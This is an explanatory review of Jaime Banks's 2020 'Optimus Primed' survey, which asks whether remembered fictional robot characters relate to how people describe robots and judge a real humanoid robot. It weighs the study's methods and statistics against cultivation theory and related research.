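# Jaime Banks's "Optimus Primed" study of fictional robots and how people judge real ones

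## What the study asked and the ideas behind it

In *Optimus Primed* (2020), the communication researcher Jaime Banks examined whether the robots people remember from fiction are related to how they think about real ones. Banks surveyed 410 US residents, who described in their own words what a robot is, named the robot characters they could remember from print, screen and games, and then judged a real humanoid robot shown on video. Neither the number of characters people named nor their feelings about those characters had a detectable link to their descriptions of robots. But people who felt more sympathy for the characters trusted the real robot slightly more and were slightly more willing to believe it can feel. Banks was then at Texas Tech University and is now at Syracuse University.

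The question matters most for people who have never interacted with a robot, because much of what they know may come from fiction. Banks framed it by combining cultivation theory, a theory of media influence, with an account from cognitive psychology of how people store and use knowledge.

### Cultivation theory

According to cultivation theory, long exposure to recurring media portrayals shapes what people think the real world is like. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out the theory in a 1976 article on violence in American television. They argued that television was likely to be "the chief source of repetitive and ritualized symbol systems" for an enormous and varied public. Their claim was about the full range of programs people watch over many years and had little to do with any single film or episode. They wanted to know whether years of crime drama leave viewers thinking the world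 is more dangerous than it is, while other researchers of the time were studying whether a violent program makes viewers aggressive.

Researchers test the theory by first recording what television shows and then surveying people about the real world. For example, crime is at least ten times as common in prime time as in reality, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, an encyclopedia entry on the method. The survey questions don't mention television, so that respondents don't think about where their beliefs came from. In *Violence profile no. 11*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) counted people who watched under two hours a day as light viewers and those who watched more than four as heavy viewers. Heavy viewers made up 27 to 33 percent of respondents in the national surveys they used, from 1975 to 1978. If heavy viewers agree more often than light viewers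 that crime is rising, the gap counts as evidence of cultivation.

Heavy viewers differ from light viewers in other ways, such as age, class and education, and any of these could produce the gap. To address this, Gerbner and colleagues compared heavy and light viewers within groups, such as people who had been to college, and also calculated correlations that held several characteristics constant at once. Critics thought this was not enough. Jamieson and Romer (2014), in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*, describe a Toronto study that found no link between heavy viewing and fear once it accounted for crime in people's neighborhoods. Other critics reanalyzed Gerbner's survey data with more demographic controls, and the effect disappeared there too.

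Gerbner's group answered that television can pull different groups toward a common view, a process they called mainstreaming. In their data, non-white respondents were more mistrustful overall than white respondents. But watching more television went with less mistrust among non-white respondents and more mistrust among white respondents. Averaging over everyone could hide both patterns. This reply is reasonable, but if a link in either direction can count as cultivation, the theory becomes much harder to refute.

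These effects are small on average. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021), in *Television, Continuity, and Change*, pooled 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples across five decades of research and found an average correlation of .107, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If half of a population watched a lot of television and half watched little, and half of the whole population held some belief, a correlation of .107 would mean that about 55 in 100 heavy viewers held the belief, against 45 in 100 light viewers. Defenders of the theory point out that light viewers have also seen a great deal of television over their lives, so comparing the two groups may understate its influence. But nearly all the studies in an earlier meta-analysis, which found an average of .091, measured viewing and beliefs only once, and a correlation that small could come from differences between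 viewers that nobody measured.

In a survey like Banks's, with 410 people and the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, a test of a simple correlation would detect a true value of .107 a little less than six times in ten. A null result from a sample of that size is therefore weak evidence against an effect of typical size.

There is also some doubt about which kind of exposure should matter. Hermann and colleagues found a stronger effect for television viewing overall than for viewing of particular genres, as Gerbner would have expected, although the effect of overall viewing has weakened over time. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023), a later meta-analysis of 66 samples, found an average effect of .123, with larger effects for exposure to specific types of content than for social media use in general. Robot characters are specific content, and a person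 can watch a lot of television without seeing one.

One finding about crime drama is relevant to Banks's study because it shows why a researcher might want to measure people's ideas about robots separately from their feelings. Jamieson and Romer compared the amount of violence in popular television dramas between 1972 and 2010 with Gallup's polls on crime. When violence in the dramas rose above its long-term trend, more Americans said they were afraid to walk alone at night near their homes, even with the national crime rate held constant, but they were no more likely to say that crime in their area had increased. Jamieson and Romer suggest that drama draws viewers into a story and affects their emotions without changing their view of the facts. The evidence is limited because the analysis uses only 25 yearly observations of fear.

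### Mental models, priming and heuristics

Cultivation theory doesn't specify what form media influence takes in a person's mind. Banks's answer starts from mental models, the sets of linked ideas that people use to describe, explain and predict things. One person's model of a robot might include "metal," "programmed" and "works in a factory"; another's might include "talks" and "wants to be human." The ideas can be true or false, and they can come from experience, conversation or films. The links matter as much as the ideas, because if "programmed" connects to nearly everything else a person associates with robots, it will come up whatever aspect of a robot they think about, whereas an idea with a single link seldom will.

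Priming means making an idea easier to call to mind by presenting something associated with it. It works through a process psychologists call spreading activation, in which bringing one idea to mind makes the ideas linked to it easier to call to mind too.

Banks gives the example of someone who sees film after film in which the robots are silver and humanoid, until "silver" and "humanoid" become fixed parts of that person's model of a robot. In many of these films the robots also attack people, so "violence" joins the model and becomes linked to the other two ideas. When the person later meets a real robot that is silver and humanoid, its appearance primes those two ideas, activation spreads to "violence," and the person expects the robot to be violent although it has done nothing threatening. Repetition in the films made the ideas permanently easier to bring to mind, and meeting the robot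 temporarily increased that effect.

Banks did not test that hypothetical sequence. In a second example, the game *Halo* and the novel *Neuromancer* portray artificial intelligences as digital beings without an ordinary physical body. A person who knows AI only from stories like these might not recognize a physical robot as artificially intelligent.

People also judge by heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard judgment with an easier one. Instead of working out whether an unfamiliar robot deserves trust, a person may go by how warmly they feel about robots, and that feeling may come from a film without the person noticing. Because this shortcut does not require any particular belief about how robots work, Banks later used it to explain how sympathy for characters could go with trust in a real robot while people's descriptions of robots showed no such connection.

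### The earlier study of older adults

Banks partly repeated a survey that Sundar, Waddell and Jung reported in *The Hollywood robot syndrome* (2016). They wanted to know whether older people would accept robots as helpers, for example to fetch water or give reminders about pills, and whether films had made older people more or less anxious about the idea. Their 379 participants were aged 60 to 86, with an average age of 66. Each listed up to three films with robots that they remembered watching, then answered questions about those robots and about robots in general. According to *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, Penn State's account of the research, 160 people named one film, 129 named two and 90 named three.

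People who recalled more portrayals were less anxious about robots. Those who recalled more human-looking robots, or robots they felt more sympathy for, had more positive attitudes. Waddell was surprised that the number of portrayals mattered regardless of what the robots were like. The films people named most often included *The Terminator* as well as *Wall-E*, and one might have expected memories of a killer robot to raise anxiety.

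Sundar said that Hollywood's portrayals reduce anxiety, but a survey cannot establish that causal claim. People who are already comfortable with robots may choose more films about them or remember those films better. The range of answers was also narrow. Participants could get credit for at most three films, and everyone in the analysis had named at least one, since the three groups add up to all 379 participants. The results therefore cannot show how people who remember no robots compare with the rest.

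Banks kept Sundar and colleagues' method of asking people to name robots from memory and rate them for sympathy, but sampled adults of all ages and let them draw on books and games as well as films. Participants judged a particular robot they had just watched, whereas Sundar and colleagues had asked about robots in general. Banks also added questions about what a robot is, which made it possible to compare the characters people remembered with their mental models.

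### The three research questions

Banks first wanted to know what ideas make up people's mental models of robots, and how those ideas fit together. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred what these models contained from people's ratings of a robot, or had assumed it. Banks let participants answer in their own words and found six groups of ideas.

The study next asked whether the robot characters people remember are related to their ideas about robots. People who can name many characters, or who think of them as good and sympathetic, might describe robots differently than others do. Finally, the study asked whether those characters or ideas are related to how far people trust a real robot, what kind of mind they think it has, and whether they would work with it.

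Banks posed all of these as open questions rather than predictions, which was sensible given the state of the evidence. Gerbner's group held that researchers must study what television shows before presuming how it affects viewers, and Banks did not count how robots appear across books, films and games. Without such a count, it is hard to predict what someone familiar with a lot of robot fiction would believe.

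The second departure from Gerbner's method is more serious. Cultivation theory is about how much people have watched, but Banks measured character recall, the number of robot characters a participant could name from memory. Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, reviewed how researchers had measured exposure to television and thought the simplest measure was the most defensible: asking people how many hours they watch on an average day or in an average week. Even that depends on people's own reports, and different measures of viewing can disagree badly. Potter cites two researchers who had the same people keep a viewing diary and rate how often they watched each type of program. For every type except cartoons, the two measures correlated only weakly and inconsistently.

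Recall measures viewing only indirectly. A person who has seen the *Star Wars* films twenty times may name two robots, while someone who has seen six different robot films once each, and has a good memory for names, may list six. Age, interest in science fiction and patience with surveys could also change the count without any difference in viewing. Sundar and colleagues had the same difficulty. They wrote of "past exposure" to robots in the media but counted the films that people remembered.

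Recall is a fairly good measure for the priming part of Banks's argument, because a real robot could easily remind people of a character who already comes readily to mind. It is a much weaker measure of cultivation, because repeated portrayals might shape a person's idea of a robot long after the person has forgotten the individual characters. Banks mentions a related possibility, that frequent exposure makes people like robots more whether or not they can recall any of them, and warns against rejecting cultivation theory based on a study that measured recall rather than how much people watched.

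## Finding out what people think a robot is

### The sample and the order of the survey

Banks recruited the 410 participants through Qualtrics, a survey company that pays people to answer questionnaires, and used quotas so that the sample would roughly match the US population. The average age was 46, 50.5 percent were women and 58.8 percent were white. Nearly half had at least a bachelor's degree, a higher share than among US adults. Banks dropped people who rushed, who failed a check that they could see and hear a video, or whose written answers looked like a bot wrote them, and then recruited replacements to keep the sample balanced. Even if a sample like this matches the population on age and region, people who sign up for paid online surveys are probably more at ease with technology than average, and that could affect how they describe robots.

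The survey took about half an hour. After giving their age, education and similar details, participants described in their own words what a robot is. They named robot characters from memory, up to three each from print, from film and television, and from games and other interactive media. Next they watched a video of "a real robot named Ray." Ray is a RoboThespian, a humanoid robot made by Engineered Arts, and in the video it answers the question "Are you a real robot?" by describing what it can do. Finally, participants rated Ray's mind and trustworthiness and decided whether they would accept an invitation to work with it on a project.

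Banks asked the open questions first so that naming characters would not influence the answers. Someone who has just typed "R2-D2" and "the Terminator" may well describe robots as metal and humanlike, even if they would otherwise have thought of a factory arm. An interview study of care workers, *Robots in healthcare as envisioned by care professionals* (2022), took a similar precaution by referring to robots only in vague terms. Some of the care workers still drew on science fiction when they said what came to mind, while others described what a robot does. Banks hoped to observe this kind of unprompted influence from fiction.

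This order kept the video from influencing the descriptions. But every participant had been thinking about fictional robots shortly before watching Ray, so those characters could have influenced the later ratings more than they would in ordinary life. Banks could have measured this effect by having half of the participants watch the video first.

### From written answers to a map of keywords

The three open questions asked participants what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. The three answers combined averaged 57 words and ranged from 3 to 430. A person's ideas about robots have no clear boundary, so the study had to limit what it asked about. Banks chose these topics because earlier research suggested that people categorize robots by how they look, what they do and what kind of thing they seem to be. The study's stated aim was to learn about people's mental models of social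 robots, which are robots that interact with people. But the questions mentioned only "a robot," and many participants wrote about assembly lines and vacuum cleaners.

Banks assumed that when people write, their words stand for ideas and the way they combine those words reflects how the ideas are linked. To find these patterns, Banks used a program called Leximancer. According to its manual (Leximancer, 2011), the program removes very common words such as "and" and "of," divides the text into blocks of typically two sentences, and picks out the words that appear most often. It then counts how often these words occur in the same block. Words in different blocks don't count as occurring together, since the writer may have changed the subject in between.

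Suppose a participant had written, "A robot is a machine programmed to perform tasks. It looks like a metal human." These two sentences make one block with six of the keywords in Banks's study: "machine," "programmed," "perform," "tasks," "metal" and "human." Six words form 15 pairs, so the block would add one to the count for each pair. Repeating this for all the answers gives a network in which the strength of the link between two keywords is the number of blocks that contain both.

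Banks's network had 25 keywords. According to the paper, each appeared in at least 5 percent of the blocks, but the published counts don't fit that rule. One group of keywords alone covers 609 blocks, so 5 percent of the total must be at least 30, but five keywords appear in fewer than 30. The error is small and affects only rare words like "information" and "physical."

The program also draws the keywords on a map, placing words that often occur together close to each other, and circles the clusters. The user sets the size of the circles, from 0 percent, where every keyword is its own group, to 100 percent, where all of them form a single group. Banks tried the settings in steps of 10 and chose 40 percent, a little above Leximancer's default of 33, as the most interpretable, meaning that the groups were specific enough to answer the research question and each centered on one clear idea.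 Banks then read the keywords in context, named the groups, and merged a group of examples, mostly factory robots and robot vacuums, into a larger group about performing tasks.

This is a reasonable way to explore a body of text, and Banks put the results for every setting online. But the number six depends partly on Banks's judgment. Two of the six groups contain only one keyword each, "computer" and "commands," and both words occur most often with "programmed." With slightly larger circles, they might have joined the programming group, leaving four.

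### The six components

For each keyword group, Banks recorded whether a participant's answers contained at least one of its keywords. The table lists the six components in order of how many people mentioned them.

| Component | What it covers | Keywords | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational Ontology | What kind of thing a robot is compared with a human, and how it relates to humans | human (including "person" and "people"), mechanical, device, artificial, physical | 79% |
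| Performance | Carrying out tasks, especially complex or repetitive ones | tasks, perform, machine, used, capable, assembly, complex, line, manufacturing, vacuum | 77.6% |
| Programming | The code, information and design that determine what a robot does | programmed, functions, designed, information | 71.5% |
| Morphology | A robot's body, parts and materials | arms, parts, take (as in "take the form of"), metal | 41.2% |
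| Computer | A computer that is in the robot, controls it or works with it | computer | 29.3% |
| Commands | Instructions that a robot receives and follows | commands | 9.5% |

The shares add up to an average of about three components per person. The most common picture is a machine that people have programmed to do a job. When participants wrote about performance, a few mentioned talking or interacting, but most referred vaguely to tasks, nearly always ones done for humans. Participants who mentioned computers usually described the computer as controlling the robot, and so as separate from the body that does the work. Some who mentioned commands thought a robot must obey them, while others wrote as though it could choose.

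Relational Ontology is the least uniform of the six. Some participants stressed that robots are not human, some stressed how much they resemble humans, and some did both. All of them either compared robots to humans or simply mentioned people.

Five keywords form the core of the network: "tasks," "programmed," "human," "perform" and "machine." Keywords occurred together 2,870 times in all. Each of these links counts once for each of its two keywords, so the keywords' link counts add up to 5,740. "Tasks" has 699 of these, or 12.2 percent, whereas an even spread over 25 keywords would give each one 4 percent. The five core keywords together have 53 percent.

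Some of these links reflect common English phrases more than ideas about robots. The strongest link in the network, with 121 shared blocks, is between "perform" and "tasks," which form a stock phrase. Similarly, "line" appears in 27 blocks and shares 25 of them with "assembly." Someone who writes "assembly line" means one thing, but the program counts two keywords and a link between them.

Banks also concluded that people's models probably vary a lot outside the core, because the other keywords were less frequent and had fewer links. This may be true, but infrequent words are weak evidence for it. "Metal" appears in 75 blocks, and many people who didn't write it would surely agree that robots are usually made of metal.

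### How tightly the ideas fit together

Banks described the network as fairly tightly knit, based on its clustering coefficient of 0.899. For each keyword, one works out what share of the possible links among the keywords connected to it actually exist. The coefficient is the average of these shares and runs from 0 to 1. Banks interpreted a high value as a sign that the ideas form a model of one thing rather than a loose collection.

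But a coefficient of 0.899 is only slightly higher than chance would produce. Twenty-five keywords form 300 possible pairs (25 × 24 ÷ 2), and 260 of them are linked. If 260 links were placed at random, two neighbors of any keyword would be about as likely to be linked as any other two keywords, so the coefficient would be about 260 ÷ 300, or 0.87. The high value therefore mostly reflects the number of links. Links form easily because two keywords need to share only one block in the whole body of text, and the most common number of shared blocks was one. Descriptions of cars or dogs might well give a similar result, and without such a comparison the coefficient provides little evidence that ideas about robots are especially coherent.

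The network also pools everyone's answers. One person may connect metal with arms and another may connect arms with assembly lines, and the combined network will contain both links even if nobody holds all three ideas together. Banks pooled the answers because individual models differ so much in form that they are hard to compare directly, and because cultivation theory is about beliefs that a whole public shares. Still, a coherent pooled network does not imply that the individual models are coherent.

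The keyword centrality scores also have a problem. Betweenness centrality measures how often a keyword lies on the shortest path between two others. The standardized version divides the raw score by 276, the number of pairs that the other 24 keywords can form, so it cannot exceed 1. But Banks reports standardized scores of 7.05 for "tasks," 4.00 for "human," 3.78 for "programmed" and 1.34 for "machine." The division is correct (1,946.68 ÷ 276 is 7.05 for "tasks"), so the raw scores must be too high.

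Banks calculated these scores with a free program called SocNetV. Its developer, Kalamaras (2014), explains in *SocNetV version 1.5 released* that users must choose whether to count the strength of links and whether to invert it, since a large number can mean either that two items are close or that they are far apart. Neither choice could raise standardized betweenness above 1, but inverting link strength might explain an odd result for eigenvector centrality. Keywords with strong links to other well-connected keywords should score high on this measure, yet "tasks" has the lowest score of all 25 keywords, and "physical," which appears in only 24 blocks, has the highest. Banks took this to mean that rare words like "physical" have an indirect influence in people's models.

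Whatever went wrong with the other measures doesn't affect the simple counts of links. "Tasks," "programmed," "human," "perform" and "machine" have the most links, and the claim that these words form the core should rest on those counts.

### What the questions and the coding can miss

A person asked how a robot works will naturally write about programs and computers. The three questions don't cover what robots might do to people, whether robots feel anything, or how the participant feels about them. In Banks's example of media influence, films lead a viewer to expect violence from silver humanoid robots, but a participant could answer all three questions fully without mentioning violence.

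Studies with other prompts show how much the wording matters. For *What do we expect from robots?* (2021), Brondi, Pivetti and colleagues asked 422 young Italians for up to five words that came to mind when they heard "robot." The most common were "technology," given by 28.9 percent, and "future," given by 22 percent. "Film" came from 14.9 percent, "coldness" from 6.6 percent and "Isaac Asimov" from 6.2 percent. None of these is among Banks's 25 keywords. Only 6.2 percent of the Italians answered "programming," while 71.5 percent of Banks's participants used a keyword from the Programming group. Part of this gap must exist because five words leave less room than 57, and the Italians were also much younger, with an average age of 21. But Banks's question about how a robot works probably contributed too.

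Other studies that asked for associations had similar results. *Making sense of social robots* (2016) found that 212 Portuguese adults associated robots mainly with technology, help and the future. For *What comes to mind when people are asked questions about robots?* (2018), Naneva, Webb and Prescott questioned 33 people in a public space in Sheffield. Their first associations were mostly words like "metallic" and "artificial," much as in Banks's survey, but when they were asked to list three robots, half of those they named were fictional. The same person can apparently define a robot in mechanical terms and think of *Star Wars* when asked for an example.

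People mention feelings more readily when they are describing a particular robot. In *What is in three words?*, Damholdt, Vestergaard and colleagues (2019) asked participants for the first three words that described the Telenoid, a remote-controlled robot with minimal human features. Participants had either watched it on video or talked with it in person. They often chose adjectives for its effect on them, a category that includes "uncanny" and "cute."

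Fear may not be a common part of what people think a robot is, in which case Banks's participants weren't hiding it. Only 2.4 percent of the Italians wrote "danger," although they could have written anything. People may also express fear in many different words, such as "kill," "take over" and "threat," each too rare to become a keyword. Banks acknowledges that an idea can be part of people's mental models without showing up in the analysis.

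The rule for deciding who holds a component adds to the uncertainty, because one keyword is enough. Anyone who wrote "a robot is a machine" counts as holding Performance, and anyone who wrote that robots help people counts as holding Relational Ontology. Performance has ten keywords and Commands only one, so Performance is much easier to mention by accident. Longer answers will also tend to contain more components, whatever the writer believes.

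The rule also does not account for what people said about the idea. A participant who wrote that robots are nothing like humans gets the same score for Relational Ontology as one who wrote that they are almost human. If a lifetime of watching films had moved someone from the first view to the second, Banks's coding would not have shown the change.

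## Testing whether remembered characters matter

### Naming and rating the characters

Each participant could name up to nine characters, and those who had forgotten a name or title could describe the character or plot instead. Banks checked each answer against Wikipedia, fan summaries or the work itself and dropped any that matched no known character, which probably excluded some vague descriptions of genuine characters.

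Most of the characters people named came from film and television, with an average of 2.1 per person, compared with 0.6 from print and 0.4 from games. R2-D2, C-3PO, the Terminator, WALL-E and the Transformers came up most often. Some people named real products such as Alexa, Siri and the Roomba. Banks kept these answers because most of the people who gave them seemed to know the products from media (one wrote "the ones in the Verizon commercial").

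Participants then rated how bad or good each character was and how much sympathy they felt for it, both on seven-point scales. Banks averaged each person's ratings, so someone who named only WALL-E and felt great sympathy for him has the same score as someone who felt that way about nine characters.

### Judging Ray

The video of Ray came from the robot's manufacturer, and Banks removed the branding. Ray has a rigid face and a male voice, and it asks viewers whether they think it is real. Participants could not continue the survey until the video had finished.

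Participants rated Ray on seven-point scales that Banks and other researchers had developed earlier. Twenty items covered three mental capacities: affective capacity (having feelings), social-moral capacity, and reality-interaction capacity (sensing the world and acting in it). Ten more covered moral agency (whether Ray can tell right from wrong and act on it, and how far it depends on its programming). The trust items measured trust in Ray's reliability and capability separately from trust in its ethics and sincerity. The invitation to work with Ray was hypothetical, and participants could only accept or decline it.

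Most people saw Ray as a capable machine without much of an inner life. Ray's average ratings were 5.81 for dependence on programming and 5.02 for reality-interaction capacity, but only 2.42 for affective capacity. So the people Banks describes as more willing to believe Ray can feel mostly just rejected the idea less firmly.

### The number of characters

Banks found no link between character recall and either the six mental model components (R² = 0.135, F(6, 42) = 1.092, p = 0.383) or the eight judgments of Ray (R² = 0.083, F(8, 40) = 0.454, p = 0.880). R² is the share of the variation in recall that the other variables account for.

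These results are much weaker than they look, because the tests appear to include only 49 of the 410 participants. The second number in the brackets after F is the number of people minus the number of predictors, minus one. In the test with six predictors, that number is 42, which means 49 people were included. The test with eight predictors also gives 49.

With 49 people, only a very strong relationship would have been significant. R² had to reach about 0.25 in the test of components and 0.30 in the test of judgments, whereas 0.03 and 0.04 would have been enough with all 410 participants. The observed values are also about what one would expect if recall were unrelated to the outcomes. In a sample this small, six irrelevant predictors give an average R² of 0.125, and eight give 0.167. So the data show no sign of a link, but the tests could easily have missed one. A simple correlation of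 .107, the average in cultivation research, would be significant in only about one in nine samples of this size.

Banks does not explain the missing cases. The published averages also suggest that a problem arose when the characters were added up. The reported total averaged 6.63 characters and ranged from 4 to 9, but the averages for the separate media add up to just over 3, or about 3.5 if real products are counted separately, so the total can't describe the whole sample. It probably describes the same 49 people, in which case everyone in these two tests had named at least four characters, and the tests don't cover people who remember one or two. Banks had data from many more people, since the analysis of character ratings described below used about 403.

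Sundar and colleagues found that older adults who recalled more robot films were less anxious about robots. Banks suggests several reasons for the different result in the later study. The earlier study covered only older adults and films, and age may affect which portrayals of technology people have seen. Games often cast robots as companions in combat, while recent films tend to make them independent heroes or villains. Voice assistants and robot vacuums had also become more common since the earlier study. Any of these could be right, but differences in sample size and measures may be enough to explain the results. Sundar and colleagues had 379 participants and Banks apparently had 49. Banks also didn't measure anxiety, so the two studies tested different relationships.

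### Character ratings and ideas about robots

Banks next tested whether goodness and sympathy ratings predicted which components people mentioned. For each of the six components, Banks ran a separate logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change as a predictor rises. None of the models was significant, and the closest was for Computer (p = 0.127).

The narrow margins of error show that these tests used several hundred people, so their results deserve more weight than those for recall. For example, each extra point of sympathy multiplied the odds of mentioning programming by 0.99 (95 percent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.21), which rules out a large effect per point but not a modest one. The coding also doesn't capture what people said about each idea, so it could miss a real difference in what fans of sympathetic robots believe.

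### Character ratings and judgments of Ray

The study's main positive result comes from a canonical correlation analysis, which relates two sets of variables, here the two character ratings and the eight judgments of Ray. The analysis combines each person's values in each set into a weighted score, using the weights that make the two scores correlate as strongly as possible. It then computes a second pair of scores, uncorrelated with the first. Statisticians call each pair a function.

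The overall relationship was significant but weak (Wilks's lambda = 0.915, F(16, 786) = 2.246, p = 0.003). Wilks's lambda runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two sets have no linear relationship. Only the first function was significant. People who rated their characters as better and more sympathetic tended to trust Ray more in both senses, accept the invitation more often, and attribute more feeling to Ray. Sympathy had a much larger weight than goodness in the character score (0.79 against 0.30), which is why Banks's discussion concentrates on sympathy.

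In Banks's study, the combined score for character ratings and the combined score for judgments of Ray have a squared correlation of only 0.07, so they share about 7 percent of their variance. Banks also reports that the model explained "77.5% of variance shared between variable sets." This figure is best read as the first function's share of whatever relationship there is, not as the share of people's judgments that character ratings explain. UCLA's *Canonical correlation analysis*, a guide to output from the statistics program SPSS, explains a percentage of this kind. In its example, the first function has 87 percent of the total even though its two scores share only 21.5 percent of their variance. Banks's numbers fit this reading. If the first function accounts for 77.5 percent of the relationship and Wilks's lambda is 0.915, the squared correlation works out to 0.066, which rounds to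 0.07.

Even 7 percent is probably too high. Because the method chooses the weights that produce the highest correlation, it finds some correlation in any sample. With this many people and variables, the first function would have a squared correlation of roughly 0.03 on average even if character ratings and judgments of Ray were unrelated.

The table gives the rounded correlations between the combined character score and each judgment, calculated from the published figures.

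| Judgment of Ray | Average on the seven-point scale | Correlation with character score |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in ethics and sincerity | 4.00 | 0.18 |
| Trust in reliability and capability | 4.98 | 0.17 |
| Accepting the invitation | yes or no | 0.15 |
| Affective capacity | 2.42 | 0.13 |
| Moral agency | 3.11 | 0.10 |
| Social-moral capacity | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| Dependence on programming | 5.81 | 0.08 |
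| Reality-interaction capacity | 5.02 | 0.04 |

Banks interpreted only the top four. A person whose character score was one standard deviation above average would be expected to rate Ray about 0.3 points higher on ethical trust and 0.2 points higher on affective capacity. That would raise the affective capacity rating from 2.4 to about 2.6, still well below the middle of the scale.

### People who described robots as programmed

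Banks also tested whether the components were related to judgments of Ray, again with one logistic regression per component. Only the model for Programming was significant (p = 0.001). People who had mentioned programming rated Ray higher on reality-interaction capacity (p = 0.044) and lower on affective capacity (p = 0.050).

The overall result for the Programming model is fairly solid and would survive a correction for testing six models, but the two specific links are much less certain. Six models with eight judgments each produce 48 coefficients, and two or three of them should fall below 0.05 by chance alone. Banks published only 42, because the table leaves out ethical trust in every model. Of those 42, the coefficient with the lowest p-value (0.016) links mentioning computers to rating Ray lower on moral agency, but Banks set it aside because the Computer model as a whole wasn't significant.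 The Programming model is also of little practical use for predicting who mentioned programming, since it classified 71.5 percent of participants correctly, the same as guessing that everyone had.

Banks suggests that people who think of a robot as a programmed thing see it as able to work but unable to feel. This is plausible, and Banks points out that it could matter ethically, because people have often denied personhood to beings they see as able to act but not to feel. In the abstract, Banks goes further and associates technical ideas with "a more utilitarian approach to actual robots." The data don't support that very well, since none of the components was significantly related to trust in Ray or to accepting the invitation.

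Careless answering could produce the same pattern. Someone rushing will write a short description, which is less likely to mention programming, and may click near the middle of every scale. A rating of 4 is high for Ray's affective capacity and low for its reality-interaction capacity, so careless participants would seem to think Ray was more able to feel and less able to interact with reality than other participants did. In all six models, people who mentioned the component tended to rate Ray's affective capacity lower, which is consistent with longer and more careful answers being part of the reason. Banks's screening of the sample should have reduced this problem but may not have eliminated it.

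### Sympathy as a shortcut

Sympathy for characters went with trust in Ray but had no detectable link to what people said a robot is. To explain this, Banks proposes that the sympathy becomes a heuristic. Following a character's troubles in a story lets the audience practice caring about a robot, and for people who have never dealt with a real one, these characters come to stand for robots in general. When they watch Ray, the sympathy returns and influences their judgment without changing what they know about robots. On this account, people also have a sense of what a robot is, which works faster than their knowledge and can differ from it.

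The explanation fits the overall pattern, but the separation between feeling and knowledge is less clear than Banks suggests. Banks describes the link between sympathy and trust as "independent" of people's mental models, but never tested that link while holding the components of those models constant. Banks instead relies on separate tests that found no link between the ratings and the components. And if the Programming result is real, what people know about robots is related to how much feeling they see in them.

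Banks also describes the heuristic as the product of "cumulative" sympathy for many characters, but the study used each person's average rating, which doesn't measure accumulation. Some of the sympathy may not come from fiction. If the averages include the real products that people named, such as the Roomba, part of the correlation is between feelings about one real machine and judgments of another.

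The correlation has several other possible explanations. One is that some people give high ratings to everything. All eight correlations in the table are positive, even the one for dependence on programming, although one might expect people who see more of a mind in Ray to think it depends less on its program. But a habit of rating generously should raise all the scales by similar amounts, and the correlation for reality-interaction capacity is close to zero. Generous rating therefore probably explains only part of the pattern.

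People also differ in how readily they see minds in things. This tendency may explain why someone both feels for WALL-E and thinks Ray might have feelings, whatever films they have watched. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, Macdonald, Fiani and colleagues (2026) showed 163 people videos of five robots and measured the tendency with a questionnaire. Its effects were small, like those Banks found. It accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how alive the robots seemed and 4 percent of the variation in how willing people were to have one as a pet.

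This tendency is probably only part of the answer. An effect of 6 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. If the tendency correlated that strongly with both sympathy for characters and judgments of Ray, it would create a correlation of only about 0.06 between them, less than half of the 0.13 for affective capacity. Its true influence could be larger, because questionnaires measure such traits imperfectly. General attitudes toward robots could also contribute. In the same survey, people who disliked the idea of emotional interaction with robots rated the five robots lower, and this dislike accounted for about 5 percent of the variation on average. Banks did not measure either trait.

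The questionnaire that Macdonald and colleagues used can also help identify generous raters. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour* describes 15 items about minds, such as the extent to which the average robot has consciousness, and 15 control items about other qualities, such as how lethargic the average camera is. A person who gives high ratings to both the robot's consciousness and the camera's lethargy is probably just generous with ratings. Banks could have tested both explanations by including these items in the survey.

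Alternatively, the order of the survey may have created the link, because participants' sympathy for the characters was still fresh when they judged Ray, and some may have wanted their answers to be consistent. But the order could also have weakened the link. In *The Effects of Television Consumption on Social Perceptions*, Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998) used priming experiments to study why heavy viewers' beliefs resemble what they see on television, and concluded that people fail to discount the examples they remember from it. Banks's participants had just typed the titles their characters came from, which may have reminded them that the robots were fictional and made them less inclined to judge Ray by those characters.

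Banks acknowledges that the survey cannot establish cause and effect. Although people must have met the characters before they saw Ray, their current feelings about those characters may have formed later, or reflect how they already felt about robots. Banks also warns that the results come from a single robot and may not apply to others. Ray is a talking humanoid, so it may remind people of C-3PO in a way that a warehouse robot or a robot vacuum would not.

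The existing data could help separate the influence of the characters from that of the person rating them. A participant's sympathy score depends both on which characters they named and on how warmly they rate robots in general. Researchers could replace each person's rating of a character with the average rating from everyone else who named it. If people who remember widely loved characters still trusted Ray more, generous rating and a readiness to see minds would be less likely explanations, although people who like robots may also remember the lovable ones better. If the link with trust disappeared, it would probably have more to do with the people than with the characters they remember.

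## What the findings allow one to say about public intuitions on AI

### Whether watching a film changes anything

Banks could not control which characters people remembered, but Appel, Krause and colleagues (2016) controlled which film people watched. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, they randomly assigned 56 students to one of two science fiction films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an aging jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is about three journalists and the inventor of a time machine and has nothing to do with robots. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions about humanlike robots that care for the elderly, and they answered them again about two weeks later.

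The robot film made students feel that they understood such robots much better. On a five-point scale of how clear the idea was, those who saw it scored one point higher than the other group, and the gap was still 0.97 points two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use a care robot, with nonsignificant differences of 0.16 points right after the film and 0.12 points later. With so few students, the experiment would more often than not have missed a true difference below about 0.5 points, so a modest effect on willingness remains possible.

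Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect, which starts with the film giving students a clearer idea of care robots. Students with a clearer idea also felt that the robots fitted better with their principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying these steps gives an effect of 0.30 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.70). Random assignment supports only the first step. The rest relies on correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, and some of the questions nearly repeat each other. One item in the "principles" scale asked whether students were reluctant to imagine robots supporting elderly people, and anyone who is reluctant is unlikely to want to use one.

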